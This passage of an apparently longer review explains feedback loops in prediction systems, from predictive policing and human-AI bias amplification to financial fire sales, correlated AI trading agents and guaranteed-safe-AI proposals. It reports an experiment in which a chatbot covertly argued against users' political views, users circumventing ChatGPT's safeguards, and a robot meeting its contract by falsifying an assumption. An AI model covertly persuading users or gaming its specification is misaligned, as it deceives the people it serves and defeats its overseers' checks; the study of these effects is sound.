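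In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) get around this by letting the developer choose at random among several models. They start with any no-regret algorithm, one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If the algorithm produces T models in T rounds, a random choice among them is stable up to an error of its regret divided by T. The result needs no assumption about how people react, because no-regret algorithms must already work on data that an adversary chooses after seeing the model.

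In the example with the cutoff, fitting each model to all past data instead of only the latest round is enough to keep the predictions close to ½. After 1,000 rounds, the theorem guarantees that no fixed model would have had an expected squared error more than about 0.008 lower than the mixture's on the data the mixture produced.

The result also covers several developers whose models affect the same people. Earlier theorems required the square root of the sum of the developers' squared growth factors to be below 1, so they did not cover four developers with a factor of 0.5 each. Farina and Perdomo's result has no such limit.

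Farina and Perdomo suggest that this explains why common learning methods do not produce runaway feedback. But the theorem assumes that losses are bounded, which in practice means a limited range of models. If the earlier example with e = 1.1 allows only estimates between 0 and 100, the estimate climbs to 100, where the real average is 111. No permitted estimate fits better, so the model is stable, even though the feedback has gone as far as the limits allow. Farina and Perdomo also point to examples in which a stable solution has the highest possible prediction error.

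Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what retraining converges to when feedback is strong. A stable signal is a part of the outcome that the model does not influence, such as the quality of a video. Watch time depends on quality, but also on the platform's own prediction, because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose that

new prediction = 0.1 × quality + 0.9 × old prediction

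The prediction eventually settles at the video's quality, even though quality has only a tenth of the weight. A video of quality 2 that starts with a prediction of 1 overtakes a video of quality 1 that starts at 3 after 11 rounds. If the weight on the old prediction is 1.1 instead of 0.9, both predictions grow without limit and the worse video stays ahead.

The remedy in Hardt's paper is regularisation, which penalises large predictions. Developers normally use it to keep a model from fitting noise. A penalty of size δ divides the right-hand side of the formula by 1 + δ, so retraining converges whenever the weight on the old prediction is below 1 + δ. With a weight of 1.1 and δ = 0.2, the better video takes the lead after 13 rounds.

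This works best if feedback is about equally strong for every item. Suppose quality has a weight of 1, while the old prediction has a weight of 0.2 for the better video and 0.8 for the worse one, perhaps because the worse one plays automatically. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 2.5 for the better video and 5 for the worse one, which is the wrong order. A penalty of δ = 1 brings them to 1.11 and 0.83, which restores the order but not the scale.

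Developers can also measure the feedback directly. Hardt shows that two retrainings are enough in this model, because the ratio of successive changes gives the feedback strength. In the example with e = 1.1, the first three estimates after zero are 1, 2.1 and 3.31, so the changes are 1.1 and 1.21, and their ratio is 1.1. A developer could therefore see early that the process will diverge. However, if the world is also changing for other reasons, the ratio mixes the two effects, and with noisy data two retrainings may not be enough.

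The same mathematics applies to language models that learn partly from text written by earlier models. If 10 percent of each new training set is fresh human text, the difference between the model and human text shrinks by 10 percent per round and halves in about seven rounds. If developers instead keep all the old data and human text makes up 10 percent of what they add, in the long run the difference halves only each time the total number of rounds grows about a thousandfold. Both calculations assume that the model fits its data perfectly and that earlier models have not influenced the people who write the fresh text.

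### Predictive policing

Some systems have almost no stable signal to learn from. Many police departments have used software to predict where crime will occur and direct patrols there. If the software learns from the crimes that patrols discover, its data depend on where it directed the patrols.

In 2018, Danielle Ensign and colleagues described this loop with an urn that contains balls of two colours, one colour for each of two districts. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends the patrol to the matching district. If the patrol discovers a crime, the software adds another ball of that colour, which makes future patrols there more likely.

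Suppose the two districts have identical crime rates. If 60 percent of patrols go to district A, about 60 percent of discovered crimes come from A, and the records seem to justify the allocation. The same is true of any other split, so nothing moves the patrols back towards an even split. The long-run split therefore depends on chance discoveries in the early days. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, and there is a 20 percent chance that one of the districts ends up with more than 90 percent of the patrols.

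If one district has even slightly more crime, its share of patrols eventually approaches 100 percent, and it gets there faster when the difference in crime is larger. When a patrol discovers a crime on 20 percent of days in district A and 10 percent in district B, the ratio of patrols between them reaches roughly ten to one after about a hundred discoveries. With rates of 11 and 10 percent, reaching that ratio would take roughly a hundred billion discoveries. For districts with similar crime rates, the practical danger is therefore that the loop preserves an early chance imbalance or an old bias in the records.

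Residents' crime reports come from outside the feedback loop, so they weaken the runaway effect but do not remove it. For example, suppose A has twice as much crime as B, and residents report 20 crimes in A and 10 in B in each period. Patrols would discover 60 crimes if they all went to A, or 30 if they all went to B. Dividing patrols in proportion to all recorded crime eventually sends about 82 percent of them to A, which has only 67 percent of the crime. Without the reports, A would end up with all the patrols.

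Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discoveries before they reach the software, with a larger share discarded from districts that patrols visit more often. In the table, both districts have the same crime rate, but A gets four times as many patrols.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol days | 800 | 200 |
| Crimes discovered | 80 | 20 |
| Share of discoveries used | 20% | 80% |
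| Records added | 16 | 16 |

The districts now count equally, and future patrols move towards an even split. The correction leaves the prediction software unchanged, but it throws away two thirds of the discoveries in this example, and more when the split is more uneven. It also works only if patrols still visit every district sometimes and officers are equally likely to notice a crime wherever they are. If they search people more often in one district, the records remain biased after the correction.

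Real police data provide less clear evidence than the model does. In a 2016 study, Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a widely used program, to police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent officers mainly to neighbourhoods where police already made many drug arrests, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. The study was a simulation, and PredPol's makers said their product did not use drug crimes or arrests.

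A randomised trial in Los Angeles, which Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler analysed in 2018, compared patrol maps from an algorithm with maps from human crime analysts. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. That is evidence against the claim that the algorithm made arrests more biased than the analysts did. But both kinds of map relied on the same crime records, so the trial could not show whether earlier patrols had distorted those records. Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol.

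In 2021, journalists at The Markup and Gizmodo examined more than five million PredPol predictions for 38 American cities and counties. The software had disproportionately targeted neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and low-income residents. A feedback loop could produce this pattern, but so could real differences in crime or in how often residents call the police. To separate these causes, a police department would have to send some patrols to districts chosen at random and compare what they find.

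### People and AI systems that influence each other

Similar loops can involve opinions and judgements. In *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot report experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, people judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad on average. They chose "sad" about 53 percent of the time, although the faces were balanced. An AI system trained on their answers chose it about 65 percent of the time. New participants who saw the system's judgements became more likely to choose "sad".

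The AI system had turned a bias of 3 percentage points into one of 15. If new participants adopt more than a fifth of the system's bias, they end up more biased than the people who trained it, and a system trained on their answers would start from more biased data. The loop gain is then above 1, at least while the bias is small. These figures come from one artificial task in which people saw the system's answer repeatedly, so they do not show how strong the loop is elsewhere.

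Glickman and Sharot found that people's biases grew significantly more when they interacted with AI than when they interacted with other people. According to The Debrief, participants were less influenced when the researchers told them that the judgements came from another person, so trust in AI seems to be part of the cause. That trust can also be useful, since people who interacted with accurate systems made better judgements.

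Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model what happens when many people and one AI system repeatedly learn from each other. Each person makes noisy observations of some fact and tells the system what they believe. The system combines these beliefs and broadcasts the result, which each person treats as independent evidence. In reality it contains their own earlier belief, so they count the same evidence twice. The outcome depends on

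(number of users) × λ₁ × λ₂

Here λ₁ is the weight the system gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the system's belief. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group approaches the truth if the product is below 1 and becomes certain of something false if it is above 1. This happens because new observations add a fixed amount of confidence per round, while the loop multiplies the confidence already there, so above 1 random errors in the early rounds eventually outweigh all later evidence.

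With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold, but this assumes that the system adds up all the users' beliefs as separate pieces of evidence. If it averaged them instead, each user would have a weight of 1/100 and the product would equal λ₂, so lock-in would require users to trust the system more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge work against lock-in, and that nobody knows how these forces balance.

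In a test of the idea, 100 simulated people, each played by a small language model, repeatedly consulted an authority that had access to the group's beliefs. On one topic, opinions started in two opposing camps and were tightly concentrated after 200 rounds. This shows that the mechanism can work when agents follow instructions to trust an authority, but real people may be more stubborn.

The data on real use come from a large collection of conversations with GPT models. The range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts. In other cases, the range grew over time. A new version can also attract different users or change what people use it for, so the drops are only weak evidence that users' beliefs became more alike.

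A loop can also form between one person and a chatbot within a single conversation, without any retraining. Dohnány et al. argue that long conversations can reinforce harmful beliefs in vulnerable users and deepen their isolation, because the chatbot's tendencies and the user's biases strengthen each other. They propose a mechanism but do not measure how often this happens.

The evidence on social-media feeds is also mixed, as Qiu and colleagues note in their review of echo-chamber research. In a randomised experiment published in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative views on several current issues, though their party identification and hostility towards the other side did not change significantly. Switching the algorithm off had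 no comparable effect, so removing the source of an influence may not undo it. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A more direct test of whether a chatbot can gradually shift its users' opinions found only a small effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had registered voters use it for everyday tasks for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

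| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly income | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95 percent confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |
| Typical length of text about basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

Part of the reason is that the chatbot seldom had an opening to raise basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of users in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. But rarity is not the full explanation, because even among people who received at least one covert argument because of their assignment, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open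 conversation. Users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

Covert persuasion also made users slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. In a competitive market, this would limit how much covert persuasion a company could use. Velez and colleagues add that outside auditors could detect such a campaign by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers.

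The experiment may overstate or understate how persuasive chatbots can be. Many Americans have no firm opinion on basic income, so minds may be harder to change on abortion or in a presidential race. But the researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and did not train the models to be more persuasive. They measured the open conversation's effect immediately, when it was probably near its peak. In a separate test in which the chatbot praised social media, about 60 percent of the initial effect remained after three weeks.

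These results are compatible with those of Glickman and Sharot, because their participants saw the AI system's answer to the question they had to judge, whereas the chatbot's users mostly talked about other things. Influence seems to depend heavily on whether people consult a system on the subject at hand, so one measurement of persuasiveness cannot cover every use. The chatbot experiment also tested only the chatbot's influence on its users. It did not train a new model on their changed opinions, so it cannot show whether small shifts would fade or accumulate over several generations of models.

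### Where society damps errors and where it amplifies them

Prediction errors tend to fade when people can see the outcome regardless of the prediction. If a weather app wrongly forecasts rain, everyone can see the sunshine. Errors are much more likely to persist when the prediction determines which outcomes anyone observes. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. If it wrongly considers a group too risky to lend to, its own records will contain nothing to contradict this.

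Alternatives help only if they fail independently, as with an aircraft's redundant control channels. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 10 percent of reliable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will refuse one reliable applicant in 100,000, but if they share a model, all five will refuse one in ten. Testing each bank separately would show the same 10 percent error rate in both cases.

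Institutions can create a stable signal by making some decisions at random. A bank can lend to a small share of the applicants it would normally reject, and a police department can send some patrols to districts without regard to the predictions. This means extra defaults for the bank and patrols that may discover little. Small differences also take a long time to measure. To distinguish a discovery rate of 11 percent from one of 10 percent by two standard errors, a department would need more than 7,000 random patrol days in each district. With only a few hundred, it could still detect large differences, but it would have no good evidence for treating similar districts very differently.

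## Financial risk limits that amplify losses

Predictions of financial risk can also change the outcome, because firms that expect heavy losses sell, which moves prices. Many banks and funds limit their risk with a measure called value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in 100. If daily price changes follow a bell curve, this loss is about 2.33 times the portfolio's value times its volatility, the standard deviation of the daily changes. A £100 million portfolio with a volatility of 1 percent therefore has a value-at-risk of £2.33 million.

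A firm with a limit of £2.5 million can hold this portfolio. If volatility doubles to 2 percent, value-at-risk rises to £4.66 million, and the firm must sell about £46 million of assets to get back under the limit. The sale protects a small firm, which can sell at close to the current price. If many firms hold similar assets under similar limits, they must all sell at once, and the price falls before most of them have finished.

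Danielsson (2000) argues in *The Emperor has no Clothes* that market data are endogenous, meaning that past prices reflect how traders behaved at the time. Risk estimates drawn from a period when few limits were binding are therefore based on little evidence of what happens when most of them bind.

### How forced selling adds up

The loop begins when a fall in prices raises measured risk. The limits bind, firms sell, and their sales lower prices further. Suppose one firm holds 0.5 percent of the market and sells 2 percent of its holdings for every 1 percent fall in price. After a 1 percent fall, it sells 0.01 percent of the market. If selling 1 percent of the market lowers prices by 2 percent, the firm's sales cause a further fall of 0.02 percent. The firm adds 0.02 to the loop gain k, the share of a price fall that comes back as a further fall.

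The total fall T consists of the first shock s plus the share k of the total that returns through forced selling:

T = s + kT, and therefore T = s/(1 − k)

The table applies this to a first shock of 5 percent.

| Firms with the same rule | Loop gain k | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 6.3% |
| 25 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 40 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 45 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 50 | 1.00 | no finite answer |

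A firm that tests its limit alone finds that its sales add only 0.1 percentage points to the fall. The first 25 firms together add 5 points, and the next 20 add another 40. Near the threshold, a small error in the loop gain k also greatly changes the estimated fall, as small errors in the growth factor did for accumulating errors. If the true k is 0.92 instead of 0.90, the total fall is 62.5 percent instead of 50.

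The formula assumes every round works like the last, which cannot continue forever. Fifty firms in this example would have nothing left to sell once prices had fallen 55 percent. Well before that, bargain hunters would probably start buying. If they absorbed half of all forced sales by 45 firms, k would drop to 0.45 and the total price fall would be about 9 percent. The formula also ignores firms that are comfortably inside their limits and so don't have to sell after a small shock. But buyers may withdraw when prices swing widely, so each sale may move the price more than it would on a quiet day.

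### Endogenous risk and liquidity spirals

Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, distinguish between shocks that come from outside a system and shocks that the system generates or amplifies. They call the second kind endogenous risk, which arises when people react to their environment and their reactions change that environment.

Their example from engineering is London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that began to sway violently almost as soon as it opened on 10 June 2000 and was closed for over 18 months. Each walker pushes slightly sideways with every step, and when people step at random, these pushes mostly cancel out. But when the bridge moves, everyone adjusts their stance at the same moment, which makes it move more. In later tests, the sway increased only slightly with each additional walker up to 156 people, then sharply with ten more.

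Danielsson and Shin compare ordinary risk models to roulette, where bets do not affect the wheel, and real markets to poker. They accept the roulette view when a trader is small or when traders hold diverse positions. The later paper *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) describes market risk as a fixed point, where the risk traders perceive leads them to act in ways that produce exactly that risk. Like a performatively stable model, a risk estimate at this fixed point can be accurate even though traders' responses to it cause part of the risk.

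The buyers who might stop a fall can face limits too. *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) models speculators, such as dealers and hedge funds, who buy with borrowed money when others need to sell. Lenders require them to pay part of the price, called the margin, from their own capital. With a margin of 20 percent, $1 million of capital supports $5 million of assets. If the lender raises the margin to 25 percent, the same capital supports only $4 million.

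This creates two loops. In the loss spiral, falling prices reduce speculators' capital, which forces them to sell. In the margin spiral, lenders respond to falling prices by raising margins, which also forces speculators to sell. The lenders in the model set margins by value-at-risk, and they raise margins when they cannot tell whether a fall reflects bad news or a temporary shortage of buyers. A lender who knew the shortage was temporary could lower the margin instead, because the price would probably recover.

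Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that the price fall for each dollar of lost capital is

1/(A − B − C)

where A is the effect of the current margin and of other investors' willingness to trade, B is the strength of the margin spiral and C is the strength of the loss spiral. This equals the direct effect, 1/A, divided by 1 − (B + C)/A, so (B + C)/A is the loop gain. If each spiral alone has a loop gain of 0.4, each alone multiplies the direct effect by 1.67. Together they have a gain of 0.8 and multiply it by 5.

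In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, a market can also jump from one state to another. In one example, an asset worth 120 can trade either at 120, with plenty of buyers, or at about 94, with few. If speculators lose a moderate amount of capital, only a low price is possible. Brunnermeier and Pedersen see a similar pattern in Russia's 1998 default, which disrupted trading in many markets even though the losses it caused were tiny compared with the size of world markets.

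### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6 percent. Many pension funds had bought portfolio insurance, a computer-based trading strategy meant to limit their losses. The strategy imitated a put option, the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, by selling shares or share-index futures when prices fell and buying them back when prices rose. Danielsson and Shin show that the imitation is accurate only if the price moves in small steps and the fund can trade after each one. The strategy also assumes that the fund's own trades hardly affect the price.

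For example, a $100 million fund might try to keep at least $80 million by always holding shares worth four times the difference between its value and $80 million. It starts with $80 million in shares and $20 million in cash. If the market falls by 10 percent, the fund is worth $92 million and can hold only $48 million in shares, so it must sell $24 million. If the market then falls by another 22.6 percent, the fund still has about $81 million. But if it makes only a third of the required sales before the second fall, it ends up with less than $78 million, which breaks the guarantee.

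Insured funds were in roughly this position on the weekend before the crash. According to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), the US government's inquiry into the crash, portfolio insurance covered between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares. News of an unexpectedly large trade deficit and proposed legislation to end tax benefits for takeover financing had helped push the market down by about 10 percent between Wednesday and Friday. The formulas called for at least $12 billion of sales, but the funds had sold less than $4 billion. Danielsson and Shin note that many of them traded only once a day, at the opening, to save on costs.

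On Monday, portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, more than 40 percent of the volume excluding the exchange's own market makers. Three of them also sold nearly $2 billion of shares directly. Other traders knew that the insurers still had much more to sell, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices. The task force concluded that an "illusion of liquidity" had led funds to adopt the strategy. The market could absorb the sales of a few funds, but not of all of them together.

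Investigators disagreed about how much of the crash this explains. The task force gave a prominent role to portfolio insurance and to a few mutual funds that had to pay departing customers. The futures regulator, CFTC (1988), argues that the supposed cascade between futures and share prices was at most a brief and limited adjustment that resulted from the market's fall rather than causing it. Brunnermeier and Pedersen point to a complementary cause, the finances of the dealers who were supposed to buy. By the end of Monday, 13 of the firms that made markets on the New York Stock Exchange had no buying power left.

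Evidence supports both positions. London's share index was down 10 percent by midday on Monday, before trading began in New York, so that day's American futures sales cannot have caused the whole fall. But investors in London may also have sold because they expected the insurers to sell later.

The sales figures alone cannot settle the dispute, because the answer also depends on how much selling lowers prices. Danielsson and Shin put insured assets at about 3 percent of the market. After a 10 percent fall, the typical formula required a fund to sell more than 20 percent of its portfolio, so the insured funds together would sell about 0.6 percent of the market. If selling 1 percent of the market lowers prices by 1 percent, the loop gain is only 0.06, and the insured funds made the fall about 6 percent larger. If it lowers prices by 10 percent, the loop gain is 0.6, and they made the fall two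 and a half times as large. Nobody can determine the true price effect from that week's records, because many other investors were selling at the same time.

### The British gilt crisis of 2022

A clearer case arose 35 years later in the market for British government bonds, known as gilts. Many pension schemes owe fixed payments decades into the future. These payments become more expensive to fund when interest rates fall, so the schemes hedged with long-term gilts, which rise in price when rates fall. Many used liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which bought extra gilts with borrowed money and gave the lenders gilts as collateral.

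When gilt yields rise, gilt prices fall and lenders demand more collateral. The present value of the pension promises also falls, which offsets the loss on the gilts but doesn't provide cash to meet the lenders' demands. *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis* (2023) describes how such demands forced funds to sell gilts quickly, and how the market rapidly lost its ability to absorb the sales.

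On 23 September 2022, the British government announced large tax cuts and energy subsidies. Planned gilt sales for the financial year rose from £131.5 billion to £193.9 billion, according to NIESR (2024). Within days, 30-year gilt yields rose by more than 0.8 percentage points, about 0.5 of them in a single day, according to a letter from Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England.

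Borrowing made this dangerous. A fund with £100 million of its own money and £300 million of gilts would lose £48 million if gilt prices fell by 16 percent. A rise in yields of 0.8 percentage points would cause about that fall in a bond that loses 20 percent of its value for each point. The fund would then have £52 million of its own money and £252 million of gilts. To restore its original three-to-one ratio of gilts to its own money without new cash, it would have to sell £96 million of gilts.

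LDI managers told the Bank that if conditions kept worsening, they would have to sell at least £50 billion of long-term gilts quickly. According to The Independent, Cunliffe later told members of parliament that without help, many of the funds that pooled several schemes' money would have been worth less than nothing. Their lenders might then have sold the collateral, which would have lowered prices further. The managers wanted help, so their forecast may be too high. But it is more direct evidence of a loop than the 1987 records, because they said in advance what would force them to sell.

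On 28 September, the Bank of England committed to buying up to £65 billion of gilts over about two weeks, according to Central Banking's *Gilts debacle exposes financial stability risks*. The Wealth Advisor reported that yields on 30-year gilts then fell by more than a percentage point, the biggest one-day drop in records going back to 1992. The Bank eventually bought only £19.3 billion, according to Convex Trade's *2022 UK Gilt Crisis*, so the promise to buy probably helped to calm the market. Convex Trade also notes that the government reversed its main tax cut on 3 October, after the record drop in yields, which helped to calm the market further by removing part of the first shock.

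The Bank of England's *Financial stability buy/sell tools* credits the purchases with breaking the feedback loop and giving LDI funds time to become more resilient. The Bank had sold all the gilts by January 2023.

### AI agents that make the same mistakes

AI agents could bring many more traders with similar reactions into markets, because an agent that manages someone's savings usually relies on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many other products also use. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), US Federal Reserve system researchers writing in their own names, analyse this mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They show that if many agents share a model, a fault in it affects them all, and adding more agents cannot reduce the average loss in the worst cases below a certain floor. If agents also defer to one another, a social multiplier raises that floor.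 The paper's parameters are illustrative, so it does not estimate the size of the danger in actual markets.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how much models have in common. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios each and removed the part of each model's trades that simply responded to the gap between price and true value. The remaining parts were correlated between models. If ρ is the average correlation and σ² the variance for one model, the variance of the average over N models is

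ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

Only the second term shrinks as N grows. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the first term was about 0.010. If the models had been independent, averaging ten would have cut the variance to 0.0021. With the measured correlation, averaging ten models cuts the variance only to about 0.011, and averaging a thousand cuts it to about 0.010.

More capable pairs of models were more correlated, while pairs from the same company were not significantly more correlated than others. But the 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not independent evidence.

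Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in one asset. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two thirds. Language models replaced some or all of the random traders. When the models had accurate information, prices stayed closer to the true value as more of them took part. With only models trading, the average error ranged from about 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model.

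In a second simulation, every agent read eight false comments in each round, all claiming that the available estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high. Pricing errors rose as the models' share of the market grew, reaching five to seven times those in a market with only random traders. With neutral comments, every order from a model had moved the price in the right direction. With the false comments, the share of orders that did so fell to 68 percent for a Gemini 2.0 Flash model, 54 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three.

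This supports the paper's claim that shared reasoning can help or harm a market depending on the information it is based on. The evidence that capability makes the harm worse is weaker because it comes from a simulation of three models with three runs per condition. The agents also had no second source to check the false comments against. In a real market, some traders would have better information and could profit by betting against the models.

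### A simulation of synchronised selling

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) also simulates the automatic risk rules that caused forced selling in the earlier cases. AI agents manage clients' portfolios of 20 American shares, with returns drawn from real data for 1990 to 2022. Half of the agents cut their holdings when volatility rises, and 30 percent halve their holdings after a client has lost 15 percent. The agents follow programmed rules, and Kohli took their correlations from studies of real language models.

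Kohli measures how far the agents push the market down over five days, using the level that these falls exceed only 1 percent of the time. This level was 0.62 percent when agents held 1 percent of the market, 1.41 percent when they held 5 percent, and 2.16 percent when they held 15 percent. It was roughly one and a half to two times as large as with traditional automated advisers that had the same opinions but reviewed each client only once a month. Overall volatility barely changed, so a supervisor who watched only that figure would have missed the danger.

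Kohli derives the same formula as above, in which the first shock is divided by 1 − k, and a critical market share at which k reaches 1. The simulated market never got near this point. Its prices follow a square-root law, under which four times as much selling moves prices only twice as far, so each round of a cascade becomes relatively weaker. Even when Kohli made the price effect proportional to sales and gave every agent a risk rule, the estimated loop gain reached only 0.06. Agents with 10 percent of the market still deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points in a replay of the fast 2020 crash. In a replay of 2008, they made the fall 1.5 points shallower because they had sold early and started buying again before the lowest point.

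The table shows how several changes affected the measure of agent-caused falls when agents held 5 percent of the market.

| Change | Effect on agent-caused falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers instead of one dominant provider | no measurable change |
| Agents spread each sale over five days | −24% |
| Agents use different settings for their risk rules | −52% |
| Cap on agents' trading when their total volume is high | −35% |
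| Slower sales, different settings and the cap together | −63% |

Having more providers did not help because differences of opinion mostly move money between shares, whereas risk rules make agents sell shares in general. The number and size of providers did matter when false information reached only one provider's agents. The fall was 1.05 percent when that provider was dominant, with about 80 percent of all agents, and 0.19 percent when it was one of ten equal providers. When the false information reached every agent, the fall was about the same in both cases.

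Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any single model, but these results support that only for failures that stay within one model. The results also do not cover every kind of selling, because Kohli's market has no traders who deliberately buy from the agents or sell ahead of them, and no bonds or other assets that are harder to sell.

### Ways to lower the loop gain

Circuit breakers stop trading after a large fall, to give buyers time to arrive. A trading halt on the day after the 1987 crash tested this idea by accident. Index futures fell by 27 percent between 10:00 and 12:15, when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended trading in them. Most portfolio insurers could no longer sell, and the Dow rose by 125 points within 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the insurers sold again, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The market began to recover only after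 large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares.

The halt seems to have interrupted the loop without reducing the sales the formulas required. It also broke the insured funds' guarantee, which assumed they could always trade. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms recommended circuit breakers anyway, but wanted exchanges to coordinate them across shares, futures and options, because otherwise sellers can move to whichever market is still open.

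Nagaraj and Lee argue that no control that acts while a system is running can reduce the risk of an irreversible disaster. Their argument assumes that such controls cannot stop the harmful action in time. Market cascades often take hours or days, so the argument does not rule out circuit breakers against them, though it could apply to a single trade that bankrupts a clearing house within seconds.

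Capital buffers work before a cascade begins. Suppose the 45 firms in the earlier table each keep enough spare capital to absorb an 8 percent price fall before they have to sell. A 5 percent shock then stays at 5 percent instead of growing to 50. Once the buffer runs out, k is 0.9 again, so a 9 percent shock becomes 18 percent and a 10 percent shock becomes 28. A buffer is therefore most useful if it is larger than the shocks firms are likely to face, but keeping capital idle in ordinary years is expensive.

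Firms must also be allowed to use the buffer. If regulators require them to keep it full at all times, the buffer is only a stricter limit and can force them to sell sooner. Danielsson and Shin describe how, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, British regulators suspended a test that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25 percent fall in the market. The suspension lasted several weeks and avoided forced sales, but it also allowed weak insurers to keep risky positions. Lenders who hold margins steady in a crisis face the same trade-off, because they weaken the margin spiral by taking on more risk themselves.

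Variety lowers the loop gain if it makes firms act differently. If 15 of the 45 firms bought on falling prices as strongly as the other 30 sold, k would be 0.3, and a 5 percent shock would grow to about 7 percent. Using different brands of AI model does not guarantee different behavior, because the agents may still follow the same risk rules. In Kohli's simulation, giving agents different settings worked much better than slowing their selling when they reacted to volatility, but slower selling worked better when they reacted to losses. Combining the remedies had no measurable cost for clients in the simulation, but real clients whose agents sell slowly could lose more if the price keeps falling for other reasons.

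Regulators could try to measure k directly. Kohli estimates it by multiplying two slopes, how much prices respond to the agents' trades and how much those trades respond to the previous day's prices. A risk index that included this estimate explained 56 percent of the variation in later agent-caused falls across simulated economies set aside for testing. Leaving the estimate out made no difference because k was small in all of these economies, so the test does not show whether the method would give warning near the threshold. The estimate also requires trading totals from every platform, which no single firm has.

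## What safety cases for advanced AI assume about the world

A bank's risk limit covers one kind of loss in one kind of market. Developers of advanced AI want to argue that a system is safe even though it writes software, gives advice and acts on the internet for millions of people, so the environment in their argument includes much of society. Whether the system's mistakes do lasting harm depends partly on how quickly people notice and correct them.

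### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems come with quantitative guarantees built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure that others can check.

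Suppose a program controls a diabetic patient's insulin pump. The specification could require that the patient's blood sugar fall dangerously low on fewer than one day in a million. The world model would describe how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, and the verifier would prove that the program's doses meet the requirement in every situation the model covers. Without a world model, the verifier could prove only facts about the program's output, such as that it never orders more than ten units at once. If the model leaves out alcohol, which can also lower blood sugar, the proof is still correct but does not protect a patient who drinks.

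In the if-then formula for certificates, the assumption A is that the world model is accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues say the model should cover every future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification, and overestimate those effects where feasible. A model that did this would include the system's effects on its environment, so it would expose a strategy like the maze robot's, which was to meet its contract by making an assumption false.

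Some researchers argue that tests alone cannot support a strong guarantee, because tests also rely on assumptions about the environment. If a self-driving car completes a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This evidence is fairly weak, since a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37 percent chance of the same record. The inference also fails if other drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

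Dalrymple and colleagues compare today's AI with early bridges. About 25 percent of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. But AI developers, unlike bridge builders, have to contend with millions of users, some of whom are looking for weak points.

### Proofs about an unknown environment

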